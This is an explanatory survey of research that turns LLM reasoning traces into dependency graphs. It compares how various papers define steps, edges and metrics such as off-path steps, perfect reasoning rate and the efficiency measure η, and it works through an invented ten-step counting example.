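# Reasoning traces as graphs of dependent steps

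## How a reasoning trace becomes a graph

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model generates between a question and its final answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long traces full of plans, second thoughts and repeated calculations. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) collected 20 traces on ten hard mathematics questions from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. Other models write longer traces. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal et al., 2026) split traces into sentences and clauses and counted an average of 456 pieces for each problem that QwQ-32B attempted from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

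It is hard to see which sentences the answer depends on in a text of that length, so several research groups turn the trace into a graph. Each node is a step, the unit into which they divide the text. Each edge has a direction and usually runs from an earlier step to a later one that depends on it. A reader can then use the graph to ask whether an early mistake affected the answer, whether the model carried out its plan, or how much of the text went into attempts that it gave up. But two groups can draw different graphs of the same trace, so a finding about planning or wasted effort may depend as much on how the graph was drawn as on the model.

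### Why the steps do not form a chain

Some traces look much like a textbook solution, in which each line follows from the lines above it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) calls this mode linear thinking and contrasts it with backtracking thinking, in which the model revisits intermediate steps, often after a phrase such as "wait", "let me check" or "alternatively".

Planning, checking and backtracking each break the chain differently. A planning step states what to do next, so it is neither a result nor a reason for one. A checking step tests a result already in the trace. Backtracking means giving up one line of reasoning for another. The boundary between checking and backtracking matters for the graphs. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) treats discovering that a result fails as part of the check, and turning to another approach as backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns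 in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) similarly defines backtracking as the model rejecting the current branch and either returning to an earlier state or preparing to start over.

Planning and backtracking steps make up a good part of a trace. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o as an annotator model, a language model that reads a trace and marks its steps or the links between them. It classed 32.7% of the sentences as active computation, 15.5% as plan generation and 14.0% as "uncertainty management", which includes confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking. Nothing follows logically from a sentence like "let me try another way", but the text after it might have been quite different without it.

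### A ten-step example

The following invented trace is short enough to draw by hand. The question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| s1 | I'll count the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5 and add the two counts. |
| s2 | There are 50 multiples of 2. |
| s3 | There are 20 multiples of 5. |
| s4 | So the count is 70. |
| s5 | Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice. |
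| s6 | There are 10 of them. |
| s7 | 70 − 10 = 60. |
| s8 | Check: 40 numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. |
| s9 | 100 − 40 = 60. |
| s10 | The answer is 60. |

The answer is correct, but step s5 is hard to classify. It casts doubt on s4, and would probably count as uncertainty management in the categories of Bogdan and colleagues, which also includes every backtracking sentence. It hardly counts as backtracking in the narrower sense used in *Apriel-Reasoner*, because the model keeps the 70 and corrects it.

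### Steps, nodes and edges

Turning a reasoning trace into a graph requires deciding what counts as a step, when two passages belong to the same node, and what an edge means.

The size of a step varies widely. Lee and colleagues compared six schemes, including their own, and four of them treat a whole paragraph as one step. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence. They argue that it is more coherent than a token (a word or word fragment, the unit a model generates) and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Lee and colleagues split a sentence further when its clauses serve different purposes, such as when it states a value and then announces a check of it. Under that rule, s8 would become two nodes, the announcement of a check and the count of 40. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, each node is a single claim, so just stating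 the solution of a 9×9 Sudoku takes 81 nodes.

Other groups divide traces into steps with a mechanical rule. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, start a new step at every line break. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, cut at words such as "therefore" and "however" and merge fragments shorter than 100 characters. On one model's traces, this rule reached 91.5% agreement with GPT-5 Mini's cuts. If the ten-step trace were divided by paragraph instead, s1 to s4 might well be one node, and the graph would not show that the 70 combines two counts.

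The trace also reaches 60 three times, in s7, s9 and s10, which can be treated as three nodes or one. Lee and colleagues give every restatement its own node and draw an edge to it from the original. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* merges some restated claims into their first occurrence. Banfi and colleagues merge the steps that their annotator model marks as repetitions of each other, which affected 10.8% of the nodes.

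Minegishi and colleagues group steps by the model's internal activations rather than by wording. They average the activations over each step, sort the averages from all questions into 200 clusters, and treat all the steps in one cluster as the same node. One cluster contains multiplications, another additions, and a third sentences containing "wait". Such a method could well put 70 − 10 and 100 − 40 together because both are subtractions, regardless of their results.

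A succession edge means only that one step directly follows another. Minegishi and colleagues use only this kind of edge. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) also uses only the position of the text, recording whether one passage follows another, lies inside it, or covers nearly the same words. A premise edge means that the later step derives from the earlier one, which is a stronger claim. Banfi and colleagues distinguish five relations between steps and give each edge a strength from 0 to 10, and Lee and colleagues use 14 edge labels.

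Some schemes also restrict the shape of the graph. Two of the six that Lee and colleagues compared produce trees, in which every step has a single parent, so s4 can have s2 or s3 as its parent, but not both. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a step can have any number of parents, as long as no path of directed edges leads back to its starting point.

### Where the edges come from

Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to draw edges between steps. To identify logical support, a person or an annotator model judges whether a later step depends on an earlier one. To measure similarity, a program compares numerical representations of the passages and links or merges those that are close together. To measure counterfactual influence, researchers replace a step, let the model continue many times, and record what changes. To trace attention, they examine which earlier sentences the model attended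 to while it wrote a later one.

A language model uses attention to take information from earlier text. It generates one token at a time, and each of its layers has many small components called attention heads. When the model computes the next token, each head assigns a weight to every token so far. The weights add up to one, and the head passes on information from the tokens in proportion to them. Bogdan and colleagues average these weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences to get one number for the two sentences. A high number does not establish that the later sentence would have been different without the earlier one, so they also block all attention to a sentence and measure how the model's predictions for later sentences change.

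To measure such a change they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model continues the example 100 times from a text that includes s5, and 90 continuations end in 60 and 10 in 70. When s5 is replaced by a sentence with a different meaning, the answers split evenly between 60 and 70. If P is the even split and Q is the distribution with s5 in place, then D is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first.

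The support a reader finds in the text is distinct from the influence an experimenter measures in the model, and the two can disagree. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) builds its whole framework on this distinction. It calls the first semantic dependence and the second predictive dependence, meaning the extent to which the model conditions a step on the steps before it. The arithmetic in s7 needs s6, which supplies the 10. But a model that has just written s5 may already be about to subtract 10, in which case removing s6 would barely change its prediction of s7. A graph of semantic dependence would then have a strong edge from s6 to s7, a graph of predictive dependence would have a weak one, and both would be correct.

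### Four graphs of the same trace

The first graph has premise edges only. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it and that no longer suffices once any member is missing. The premises of s4 are s2 and s3, since nobody can confirm the 70 without both counts. Going through the trace in this way gives six edges:

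```
s2 ──┐
     ├──> s4 ──┐
s3 ──┘         ├──> s7 ──> s10
          s6 ──┘

s8 ──> s9          s1          s5
```

Nodes with more than one incoming edge, here s4 and s7, are merges. Liu and colleagues call a step off-path if no directed path leads from it to the final answer. Four of the nine steps before the answer are off-path in this graph: the plan (s1), the doubt (s5), and both steps of the check (s8 and s9).

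That count depends on which premises the annotator chooses. The answer in s10 follows from either s7 or s9 alone, so the definition rules out keeping both edges. Liu and colleagues likewise take one minimal set of supporting steps for the answer, and their definition does not specify which one to use when several exist. With s9 as the premise of s10, the only path to the answer would be s8, s9, s10. Seven of the nine steps would then be off-path, including the entire main calculation. In the original graph, a generous annotator might also list s5 as a premise of s7, since the double counting is the reason for the subtraction, which would reduce the number of off-path steps from four to three.

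Lee and colleagues object to graphs of this type that logical entailment cannot capture planning and verification, which are much of what reasoning models do. The second graph keeps the six premise edges and adds six more:

```
s1 ──> s2      plan, and the count that carries it out
s1 ──> s3      plan, and the count that carries it out
s4 ──> s5      result, and the doubt about it
s5 ──> s6      doubt, and the count that it prompts
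s7 ──> s8      result, and the check of it
s9 ──> s10     second derivation, and the answer that agrees with it
```

Now every step reaches the answer and none is off-path. The edge from s9 to s10 comes from a rule of Lee and colleagues, under which each conclusion must link to all earlier conclusions on the same question, whether it agrees with them or contradicts them. (Applied in full, the rule would also join s7 to s9, and the 70 in s4 to the later conclusions as a contradiction. These edges would not change which steps reach s10.)

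The second graph also has branches, which the first lacked. A node branches if more than one edge leaves it. For example, s4 leads to both the doubt in s5 and the corrected total in s7. "Branch" can also mean the line of reasoning that starts at such a node. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) defines the branching ratio as the share of nodes with more than one outgoing edge, and the convergence ratio as the share with more than one incoming edge. The branching ratio rises from 0 in the first graph to 0.3 in the second, and the convergence ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Both graphs represent the same text, so the higher branching ratio doesn't mean the model branched more.

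Whether s8 and s9 are wasted effort therefore depends partly on how we define waste. They contribute nothing to the derivation of 60 in s7, so a measure of efficiency based on the first graph would count them as waste. A reader deciding whether to trust the 60 would surely want the check. The annotator's instructions can also settle the matter in advance. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which earlier sentences each sentence depends on, and told it to make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. An annotator that follows this instruction has a reason to avoid the first graph.

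For the third graph, take succession edges only and merge the three steps that state 60:

```
s1 ──> s2 ──> s3 ──> s4 ──> s5 ──> s6 ──> [60] ──> s8

^       │

└───────┘

[60] = s7, s9 and s10
```

The path goes from the merged node to s8 and back, forming a cycle, which is a path that returns to its starting node. Minegishi and colleagues count cycles as repeated visits to a node but exclude immediate repetitions, so the move from s9 to s10 inside the merged node does not add to the count. Without merging, the succession edges would form a single line with no cycles. Any graph in which each step keeps its own node and every edge runs forward also has no cycles. Liu and colleagues point out that a cycle among individual steps would make some step depend on a later one, which the model had not yet written.

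Merging can also produce cycles from dependence edges. In the second graph, one edge runs from s7 to the check in s8, and another runs from s8 to s9. Merging s7 and s9 into one node turns these two edges into a loop. Banfi and colleagues obtain cycles this way and interpret them as signs of revisiting and verification. That interpretation is correct in this example, but with succession edges alone it would be a guess, because the loop would look the same if s8 were a remark about even numbers that checked nothing.

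The fourth graph colours the failed attempts. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph and colour its nodes as successful or failed, and then computed the failed-step fraction, the number of failed nodes divided by the number of all nodes. "Failed" here means that the model abandoned the attempt. Feng and colleagues stress that the label is no verdict on whether a step is correct, and that a trace with a wrong answer may contain no failed steps at all. On the premise edges of the first graph, with brackets for the colour, the example could look like this:

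```
s2 ──┐
     ├──> [s4] ──┐
s3 ──┘           ├──> s7 ──> s10
            s6 ──┘

s8 ──> s9          s1          s5
```

An annotator model has some reason to colour s4 as failed, because s4 gives 70 as the count and the next line withdraws it. The failed-step fraction is then 1/10, or 4/10 if the annotator treats s1 to s4 as one failed attempt. But although 70 is the wrong answer, it is the correct sum of the two counts, and s7 subtracts 10 from it, so s4 lies on the path to the answer.

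This trace has no real dead end, meaning a branch that the model abandons and that leads to no answer. It would have one if, after s5, the model had dropped the 70 and started again by observing that six of every ten consecutive integers are divisible by 2 or 5, which gives 60 directly. Nothing after s5 would then use s2, s3 or s4, and the branch would stop at s4. In a graph of premise edges, every step of a dead end is off-path, but not every off-path step belongs to a dead end. In the first graph, s8 and s9 are off-path even though the model never abandoned them.

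## Linking each step to its premises

If a graph shows which earlier steps a step relies on, a verifier can check the step against only those steps. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, before reasoning models such as o1 existed. They first asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) whether the reasoning was correct in whole solutions to arithmetic, date and letter-manipulation problems. Each of their six datasets had 50 solutions that human annotators judged valid and 50 with mistakes. ChatGPT accepted 97% of the valid solutions but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 52%.

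Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant earlier text distracted the model, so they had it write solutions in a format they called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then begins each step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses, and is supposed to cite the smallest set that suffices. The verifier checks each step in a separate query containing only that step and its cited premises, and a solution passes only if all its steps pass. Overall accuracy rose to 69%, and the share of flawed solutions caught rose to 54%.

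Part of that gain came from giving the verifier only the cited premises, since accuracy was 57% when it was given every earlier statement instead. The worked example of a check in the prompt also helped. Without it, accuracy fell to 53% even with the cited premises. The method made no difference on a task of joining the last letters of several words, perhaps because each step in that task depends on all the steps before it.

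The citations could also be wrong when the mathematics was right. In one problem, March had 0.81 inches of rain and April had 0.35 inches less. ChatGPT correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about the difference, not the one with the March figure. The verifier rejected the step. Discarding solutions like this slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. The step plainly uses both numbers, so a graph built from the model's citations would lack the edge linking the March figure to this step.

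### Finding the premises afterwards

Mukherjee and colleagues leave the solution in ordinary prose and add the premises later. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from four datasets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (MATH). The test set has 607 solutions: 203 with correct answers, 214 with wrong answers, and 190 in which GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found discrepancies in the premises of four, usually because extra steps were listed as premises.

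They tried two ways of finding premises. In the first, a model is given the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it judges each pair of steps separately, which takes 45 queries for a ten-step solution. On correct GSM8K solutions, judging pairs raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of reference premises it found) from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered its precision (the share of listed premises that were in the reference) from 89.4% to 75.3%. The models often marked a premise of a premise as a premise of the step itself. In the counting example, this would add an edge from s2 to s7, although s7 uses the 50 only through the total in s4.

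With one query per step, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96% to 98% on all four datasets, and GPT-4o had 90% to 94%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had 60% to 73%. Mukherjee and colleagues prioritize recall because a step can still be verified with an extra premise but may not be if one is missing. That makes sense for checking errors, but precision matters just as much for studying the graph itself. On MATH, about 30% of the premises that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o listed were not in the reference, and one extra edge can be enough to connect an off-path step to the answer.

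These graphs were also small and close to linear. They averaged 7.3 steps and a longest path of 6.0, so the recall figures may not carry over to traces with hundreds of steps.

### Direct and inherited errors

Mukherjee and colleagues check each step in three stages. A model first looks for calculation errors within the step alone. It then judges whether the step follows from its premises, which it is told to assume are true. The paper calls errors found in these two stages native errors. Finally, a program goes through the graph and marks each otherwise sound step that has a faulty premise. The paper calls these accumulation errors.

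Suppose s2 in the counting example had given 40 multiples of 2, and the model had used this to get a total of 60 in s4 and a result of 50 in s7. The error in s2 is direct, and s4 and s7 inherit it. Steps s3 and s6 are still correct, but a method that discards everything after the first mistake would lose them.

The table shows accuracy for each kind of step in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. In the baseline, the model sees the whole solution up to the step and chooses a label directly. In the other condition, it first finds the premises itself.

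| Model and method | Correct steps | Direct errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gains are on inherited errors, which the program derives from the graph but the baseline has to recognise from the text. Because the two methods differ in more than the amount of context, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the premises. The ablation by Ling and colleagues comes closer, since it varied only the premises shown.

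Mukherjee and colleagues report overall gains of 6 to 16 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B got worse on MATH, falling from 60.2% to 54.9%. Its accuracy on the steps of correct solutions dropped from 90.6% to 51.0%, so it was rejecting many correct steps.

Better error detection does not prove that the edges are right. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.9% on error detection with the premises it found and 81.5% with the reference premises, even though the two sets differed.

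The definition of an inherited error also works poorly for a trace that corrects itself. If an annotator marks the 70 in s4 as an error, s7 inherits the error even though it corrects the value to 60.

### A derivation as a random process

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-MATH*, use premise edges to score whole solutions. They assume that each problem has an underlying DAG. Its source nodes are facts from the question, its intermediate nodes are conclusions, and its sinks (nodes with no outgoing edges) are possible final answers, right or wrong. A solution is then a random walk that collects nodes one at a time. After the model has written v₁ to vₜ₋₁, the nodes it can write next are

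{ v : pa(v) ⊆ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁} and v ∉ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁} },

where pa(v) is the set of parents of v. In other words, a node becomes available once all its parents are on the page. The model's own probabilities decide which available node comes next, and the walk ends at the first sink. In the counting example, s2, s3 and s6 could come in any order, but s7 must wait for s4 and s6.

The framework assumes that each step is correct and leaves calculation errors to other tools. It also covers only the solution shown to the user. Zhang and colleagues regard a thinking model's hidden text as an exploration of the same DAG, with backtracking, but they do not score it. Their main experiments use models without long thinking, so the written solution is the only reasoning to examine.

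A solution is logically closed if every node except the final answer has at least one outgoing edge, meaning that some later step uses it. Zhang and colleagues call this property logical closeness. If the answer is also correct, they call the solution perfect reasoning. The perfect reasoning rate for a question is

PRR = E[ δ_close · δ_final ],

where δ_close is 1 for a closed solution and 0 otherwise, δ_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over solutions sampled from the model. In practice they sampled 32 solutions per problem and averaged over the problems.

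A closed graph has no off-path steps, because it has no cycles and so following outgoing edges from any step must lead to the answer. If some nodes are unclosed, a closed step can be off-path. The paper's secondary score, the area under a curve of accuracy against the required share of closed nodes, allows such graphs. In the first graph of the counting example, s8 counts as closed because it has an edge to s9, but neither step leads to the answer. That graph has three unclosed steps and four off-path steps.

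### Different pass rates, similar perfect rates

The abstract of *DAG-MATH* reports that model families differ significantly in reasoning fidelity even when their pass rates (the share of sampled solutions with the correct answer) are comparable. The results on AIME 2025 look rather different.

| Model | Pass rate | Perfect reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% |
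| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash solved about twice as many problems as GPT-4.1, yet their perfect reasoning rates are almost the same. One of the better examples supporting the abstract's claim comes from BRUMO 2025, another mathematics competition, where Qwen3-30B and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had pass rates of 46.8% and 43.2% and perfect reasoning rates of 21.8% and 17.8%. Even there, the gap in perfect reasoning rates (4.0 percentage points) is hardly larger than the gap in pass rates (3.6 points).

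Zhang and colleagues conclude that search can raise the pass rate while the models' underlying ability to reason perfectly stays much the same. But their own toy example suggests that solution length could explain some of the pattern. In the example, two chains of L nodes share a starting node, and one ends in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. If the model is always equally likely to extend either chain, half its answers are correct, but only (1/2)^(L−1) of its solutions are perfect, because a single node from the wrong chain leaves a step that the right answer doesn't use. With six nodes in each chain, that is about 3%. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash's solutions averaged 32.8 nodes and GPT-4.1's averaged 17.8, so Gemini had many more chances to write a step it never used.

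Steps can also go unused for reasons other than search. The paper examines a geometry solution by Gemini-2.5-Flash with 33 nodes, eight of them unclosed. Only two of these came from a change of strategy. They were areas calculated for a method that the model then dropped in favour of coordinates. Four were side remarks or results that nothing later needed. The remaining two stated the order of points on a line, which later steps relied on without citing it, so the graph lacked those edges.

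With thinking on, Gemini-2.5-Flash's pass rate rose from 52.4% to 64.0%, and its perfect reasoning rate rose from 17.0% to 35.9%. The model may have reasoned more coherently, but it may also have made its false starts in the hidden thinking text, where the metric does not count them.

### What the required format changes

To obtain the graphs, Zhang and colleagues make the model write every step in three parts: a justification (the "edge"), the numbers of its parent steps, and a single conclusion (the "node"). The prompt includes four example solutions and instructions to cite the smallest set of direct parents, leave out irrelevant steps, and make sure that every step except the last is cited by a later one. The final instruction is the definition of logical closeness, so the score partly measures how well a model follows that instruction.

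The same requirement shaped the 2,894 reference graphs that the examples come from. The researchers prompted o4-mini to revise the dependencies until every intermediate step had a use, and they dropped problems whose graphs still had unused steps after repeated attempts. To check the result, they translated 50 solutions into code and compared each step's listed parents with the earlier variables that its code used. The dependencies were right in 49. The other solution had a link between the statement that Lauren plays basketball with her friends and the number of baskets she makes, the kind of error one would expect if every step must have a use.

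They also compared the format with ordinary solutions, using GPT-4.1 on AIME 2025. The ordinary solutions came from a minimal prompt without examples.

| | Ordinary solutions | Required format |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes | 40.3 | 17.8 |
| Pass rate | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Perfect reasoning rate | 10.4% | 16.8% |

The format did not hurt accuracy, but it cut the number of nodes by more than half and raised the share of correct solutions that were closed from about 40% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the format amplifies coherence that is already present, and point out that the areas under the curve barely differ (24.7% and 25.5%). Still, a graph of a formatted solution describes text the model would not ordinarily have written.

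When Gemini-2.5-Flash with thinking drew the edges instead, under a prompt without the closure rule, the perfect reasoning rate was still higher for formatted solutions (14.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.8%). The solving model seems to have changed which steps it wrote as well as which ones it cited.

### One answer with two minimal premise sets

In the counting example, either s7 or s9 can serve as the premise of s10, but Mukherjee and colleagues write of "the necessary and sufficient subset" of earlier steps, as though each step had only one. The choice between s7 and s9 affects more than the number of off-path steps.

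| Premises of s10 | Unclosed steps | Off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| s7 | s1, s5, s9 | s1, s5, s8, s9 |
| s9 | s1, s5, s7 | s1 to s7 |
| s7 and s9 (not minimal) | s1, s5 | s1, s5 |

Three steps are unclosed whichever premise s10 is given, but the choice can change whether the answer is judged correct. If an annotator marks s4 as an error, s10 inherits the error if its premise is s7 but is correct if its premise is s9. If the reference lists s7 and a model gives s9, the model scores zero on both precision and recall for that step, even though s9 is also a good premise.

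Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be divided into node and edge in several ways, but say that the underlying DAG can be made unique if each step has a single conclusion. That doesn't help here, because s10 already has only one. Their rule for the random walk doesn't handle s10 well either. If s10 has both s7 and s9 as parents, the model must finish both derivations before it can answer, but if s10 has only s7, a solution that uses s8 and s9 alone can never reach the answer. The graph would need to allow alternative sets of parents for the same node.

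The premises a step needs also depend on how large a step of reasoning the verifier accepts. The answer follows from s4 and s6 by subtracting 10 from 70, and this set is also minimal. A strong verifier could confirm the 60 from the question alone, in which case s10 needs no earlier steps. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid such graphs by asking for steps on which the next one "directly relies". The formal definition in *DAG-MATH* allows exactly one basic operation per step, but someone still has to decide which operations are basic.

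The *DAG-MATH* prompt's rules conflict in the counting example. A minimal premise set for s10 includes only one of s7 and s9, but the closure rule requires a later step to cite each of them, and only s10 could cite s9. A model can satisfy both rules by leaving out the check, along with the plan in s1 and the doubt in s5. This may be one reason GPT-4.1's formatted solutions were so much shorter.

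## Graphs of checked claims in logic puzzles

Mukherjee and colleagues used language models to find each step's premises and to judge whether the step was correct. In a logic puzzle, a program can check whether a step is correct, because it has the rules and the solution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*. Each node in their graphs is a single claim about the puzzle, and each edge is a deduction or a restatement. They also propose a number, η (eta), to measure how efficient the reasoning in a trace is.

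Their benchmark has 21 grid puzzles from a collection by Simon Tatham, at four difficulty levels with five instances each. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial instances but only 5.7% of the hardest, and Qwen3 235B fell from 69.5% to zero. All four models tested, which date from 2025, wrote more as the puzzles got harder, with Kimi K2 going from about 10,600 tokens to 61,300. They interpret the drop in accuracy despite longer traces as a limit that more computation doesn't remove. But on five of the hardest puzzles Kimi K2 averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, so a length limit probably cut those traces off.

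The graph results cover much less than the benchmark does. The researchers drew graphs only for Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, because the traces of closed models such as GPT-5 are usually hidden. The main statistics come from 85 solved traces on one puzzle, Tents, with grids from 4×4 to 7×7.

### From a trace to a graph of claims

A Tents grid contains trees, and the player must give each tree its own tent in a cell directly beside, above or below it. Tents may not touch, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge give the count for each row and column. The slides for *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* include a solution that starts with a tree in row 4, column 1. Its tent can only go at (3,1) or (4,2), but column 2 has no tents, so it goes at (3,1). Drawn as a graph, this is:

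```
tree at (4,1) ──> tent at (3,1) or (4,2) ──┐

├──> tent at (3,1)
column 2: 0 tents ──> no tent at (4,2) ────┘
```

Berdoz and colleagues first extract the claims. One extractor matches fixed text patterns, and GPT-5.2 repairs and completes its output. GPT-5.2 also extracts claims from scratch, then checks the combined list against the trace and discards unsupported claims.

GPT-5-mini then draws the edges. For each distinct claim, it reads the trace up to that point and returns at most one application of a rule from a fixed list. Tents has eight such rules, including one that a cell must stay empty if a tent there would touch another tent. If no rule fits, the claim counts as stated and has no premises. However, the prompt tells GPT-5-mini to treat a claim as derived if any rule could plausibly explain it, and allows a placeholder for a premise that is missing from the list of claims.

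Finally, a program checks claims about tent positions against the solution and claims about the numbers against the clues. It skips claims about the partly filled grid, such as how many tents a row still needs. The skipped claims average less than 15% of the claims for every model and grid size.

Only the pattern matching and this last check are deterministic. The check establishes that a claim is true of the puzzle, so a lucky guess can pass. The edges represent which premises a claim follows from, and no program checks them. The researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen rule applications by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. They counted a single missing premise as an error, and most of the errors were of that kind. A missing premise can make a claim look unused when the solution depends on it.

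In a test of how much errors matter, one edge was removed from each graph or up to four were added at random. The resulting variation in η (its standard deviation as a share of the mean) was 3.5% to 8.1% on 7×7 grids and 11.5% to 34% on 4×4 grids. But if a quarter of the rule applications are faulty, a graph with well over a hundred claims probably contains far more than four errors. Most of the real errors are also omissions, which random changes don't reproduce.

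η also depends on which model extracts the claims. In the paper's table, the average η over the three source models ranges from about 0.15 with GPT-5.2 as the extractor to 0.22 with GPT-OSS. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that η varied by only 1.9% across six extractors. The ranking of the source models was more stable, as all six extractors gave DeepSeek's reasoning the lowest η.

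### Solution, verification and first error

The minimal claim set, C*, is the smallest set of claims that states the whole solution. In Tents, this is essentially the list of tent positions. The solution subgraph contains the first occurrence of each of these claims and every claim with a directed path to one of them. Claims outside this subgraph are off-path.

The verification subgraph starts from the same solution claims. It adds the claims derived from them that lie outside the solution subgraph, then any other outside claims that lead to those. This assumes that whatever a model derives from a finished solution is a check of it, so the subgraph can include claims that check nothing. For example, after placing the last tent, a model may write that the neighbouring cells are empty. That claim follows from a solution claim and supports no further tent, so it counts as verification.

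The graph can also omit a real check, because GPT-5-mini searches for a derivation only once for each distinct claim, and later occurrences become restatements. Under the same rules, s9 in the counting example would be a restatement of the 60 in s7, with no edge from s8. The count of 40 in s8, which the whole check depends on, would then belong to neither subgraph. This method avoids the problem of two minimal premise sets, but only by always keeping the first derivation.

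First-error depth measures how far the reasoning gets before its first error. It is the depth of the earliest incorrect claim, where a claim's depth is the length of the longest path to it from a stated claim. Depth counts deductions, not words, so an error can have depth 1 even if the model wrote a lot before making it.

### How the efficiency measure works

To calculate η, Berdoz and colleagues treat the graph as a network through which a fixed amount of "logical mass" flows. The mass starts evenly divided among the source claims, those with no incoming edges. Each claim passes on everything it receives, in equal parts along its outgoing edges, and mass that reaches a claim with no outgoing edges leaves the graph. If m(v) is the total mass that passes through claim v, its share of the flow is

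p(v) = m(v) / Σ m(u),

where the sum runs over all claims u. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v).

Entropy is highest, at log|V|, when all |V| claims have equal shares, and it falls as the flow concentrates on fewer claims. The efficiency is

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|).

The numerator is the flow's distance from an even spread over the whole graph. The denominator is the same distance for a flow spread evenly over just |C*| claims. The ratio is therefore 0 when the flow is spread evenly over the whole graph and 1 when its entropy falls to log|C*|.

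Suppose claims a and b together lead to c, and c leads to the solution d, so that |C*| = 1. The mass is 1/2 at a, 1/2 at b, 1 at c and 1 at d, for a total of 3. The shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives H ≈ 1.330 with natural logarithms. Since log 4 ≈ 1.386, η is 0.057/1.386, or about 0.041.

Adding a claim e that no other claim supports or uses creates a third source, so a, b and e start with 1/3 each, and c and d receive 2/3 each. The shares become 1/7 each for a, b and e and 2/7 each for c and d. The efficiency η falls to about 0.037, as it is meant to when a claim is unused.

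Straight chains behave differently:

| Graph | Claims | H | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b lead to c, c leads to d | 4 | 1.330 | 0.041 |
| The same, with an unused claim e | 5 | 1.550 | 0.037 |
| a leads to b, b to c, c to d | 4 | 1.386 | 0 |
| The same chain, with an unused claim e derived from b | 5 | 1.550 | 0.037 |

In a chain, all the mass passes through every claim, so the shares are equal and η is 0 however direct the derivation. Adding an unused side remark raises η. A single path has the highest entropy possible for its number of claims, although the paper describes low entropy as a sign of a single, deterministic path. η is higher when the shares are uneven, for instance when many clues feed into a few conclusions. The slides give η = 1 for deduction done entirely in the model's weights, apparently meaning that the trace contains only the solution. If the claims in the solution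 have no edges between them, the formula gives 0/0.

The absolute level of η means little by itself. In one test, η for Qwen3's reasoning was 0.82 when the graph included solution claims found by pattern matching and 0.15 when it left them out, as the main analysis does. Entropy was 3.66 both times. The researchers also tried seven other ways of starting or dividing the mass. Average η ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, but the order of the traces stayed broadly similar, and its rank correlation with the original order was between 0.78 and 0.99.

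### What the measure tracks

Over the 85 solved Tents traces, Berdoz and colleagues report these correlations with η:

| Quantity | Correlation with η | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Share of claims in the solution subgraph | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| Claim accuracy | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| First-error depth | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
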